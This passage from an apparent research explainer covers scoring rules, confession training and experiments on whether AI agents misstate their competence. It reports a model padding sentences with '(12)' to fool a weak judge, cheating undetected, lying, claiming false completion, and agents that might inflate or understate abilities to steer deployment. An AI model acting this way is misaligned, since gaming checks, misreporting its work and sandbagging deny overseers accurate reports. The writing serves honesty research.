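| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty more than halved the share of correct answers on hard questions, where giving up increased the model's reward most. Some models trained with similar rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, however, doubling the penalty did almost no harm, while on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

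A reward can also punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and still be proper. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives an agent forecasting a chance of success r a reward of r if it succeeds and r + ln(1 − r) if it fails. An agent with a true chance of 50% loses about 1.7 times as much expected reward by forecasting 70% as by forecasting 30%. Such a reward would suit a dispatcher who stands to lose a truck. In most of their tests, rewards that punished overconfidence more made models less overconfident. But with this particular reward, accuracy fell substantially on one of the mathematics sets.

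All these experiments used small models that answered single questions with known answers. For a coding agent, y would come from tests, and faulty tests would train the agent to predict their faults. Training on long tasks would also yield far fewer results for the same compute.

### Confessions

An agent often has information about its work that no test has checked, such as whether it took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward an agent for reporting this. After answering a user, the model receives another message requesting a confession. It then lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.

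During training, a second model judges only how accurate and complete the confession is. The reward for the confession never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a task undetected, it keeps the reward for its answer and can earn another by admitting what it did. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule.

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier. In its example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so training will favour the trick. If the model then falsely denies the trick, it also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the confession. But an honest admission can point to the trick in the code, so the judge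 might accept it 90% of the time. In that case, the same kind of training that favoured the trick would favour confessing to it.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. In one case, the model wrote "(12)" after a sentence to make it look as though it had the required 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of the model's failures. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

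OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, now an old model, to confess, and ran it through tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honest it was. For example, if it had broken its instructions in 20% of its responses, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations.

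Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report that this behavior violated an instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure. This improvement is useful, but it may reflect more thorough checking rather than greater honesty. To test honesty, researchers need cases where the model, before this training, knows that it broke a rule and denies it.

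*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used models that lied in particular situations, including some they had trained to lie. Training on unrelated examples of honest answers raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. Giving the model a separate honest personality worked less well than training it to be honest. This is a reason to be cautious about confessions, which also rely on a special mode of answering, though the methods differ in other ways.

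A confession also can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that the model was confused in almost all the cases where it failed to confess. A judge can easily check an admission of a particular fault, but checking a claim that there are no faults may be as hard as checking the original work. Confessions therefore seem better suited to finding known shortcuts than to estimating competence.

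### When the verdict decides what happens next

Training rewards aren't the only consequence of a verdict. Suppose the agent pays the Brier penalty but also gains b × r because people give more work to agents that sound confident. Its expected total is then

b × r − (r − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest when r = p + b/2. If b is 0.2, an agent with a 40% chance of success does best by forecasting 50%. If confidence leads to something the agent loses by, b is negative and it does best by understating its chances. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only when nothing else depends on the forecast.

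Even the dispatcher's power to cancel can distort forecasts. Suppose the software receives the Brier penalty on completed runs and gets no reward for deliveries, and the dispatcher cancels any run with a forecast below 50%. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 40% has no penalty, because the run is cancelled and nobody learns what would have happened. The dispatcher could avoid this by picking some runs at random, sending the truck whatever the forecast, and applying the penalty only to those runs.

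Training can produce these distortions even in an agent that doesn't understand its situation. An agent that has learned what its evaluations are for is a harder case. Africa and Ting argue that it might inflate its grades to influence people's trust in it, its deployment or the choice of future training data, even if the grades don't affect its reward. By the same argument, it might understate its abilities if a high score would lead people to restrict it.

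Any step in this argument could fail. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current task, and deployment must help or harm that goal. The agent must work out that its verdict affects the deployment decision, and which verdict would help its goal. It must also expect the evaluator not to catch a false verdict. Rewarding the agent only for accurate reports makes a false verdict less likely but doesn't rule it out, because other parts of its training could still have given it such a goal.

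The evidence covers only parts of this. Several of Wang and colleagues' tests show that models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they answer correctly in other circumstances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning refers to how it will be graded or rewarded. That is one of the steps, but it doesn't mean the model misstates anything.

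Confession training also seemed to worsen the result on one test, in which a high score would prevent deployment. Barak and colleagues inspected the failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid a high score. An evaluator who needed to know the model's real ability would want that explanation, but its absence is weak evidence that the model deliberately concealed its reason.

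None of these findings shows an agent in ordinary use misstating its competence to secure or avoid deployment. The false claims of completion that Smyth and colleagues found are more common, but a simpler explanation for them is that training rewarded work that looked finished.

### Telling strategy from error

Judging individual statements is unlikely to settle whether a model is being deceptive or is confused. Anthropic collected examples of deception from eight model families, including cases where models denied having certain capabilities, and a further check changed about 25% of the labels. Anthropic took this as a sign of how hard the two are to tell apart.

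It would be better to change only the consequences and see whether the forecasts move. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks under several conditions, each with a believable account of what the forecast will decide:

| What the agent learns about its forecast | If it is only overconfident | If it favours deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on it | Too high | Too high or accurate |
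| A high forecast leads to deployment | Equally high | Higher |
| A high forecast prevents deployment | Equally high | Lower |
| A high forecast leads to another model's deployment | Equally high | Little or no change |

The last condition is needed because a model may simply give whatever answer a prompt seems to call for. If its forecasts move just as much when another model's deployment is at stake, self-interest is a poor explanation. The researchers would also need to measure the agent's success in each condition, since an agent could make a low forecast come true by trying less hard. If forecasts vary by about 20 percentage points from task to task, 250 tasks per condition would usually be enough to detect a five-point shift.

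A clear shift in the predicted directions would be strong evidence that the agent adjusts its verdicts to their consequences. Finding no shift would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent might have recognised the test or not believed the stated consequences. OpenAI similarly warns in its report on GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Researchers could reduce this doubt by repeating the comparison with real decisions. For example, a company could randomly choose which of its agents' forecasts will affect the work those agents receive.
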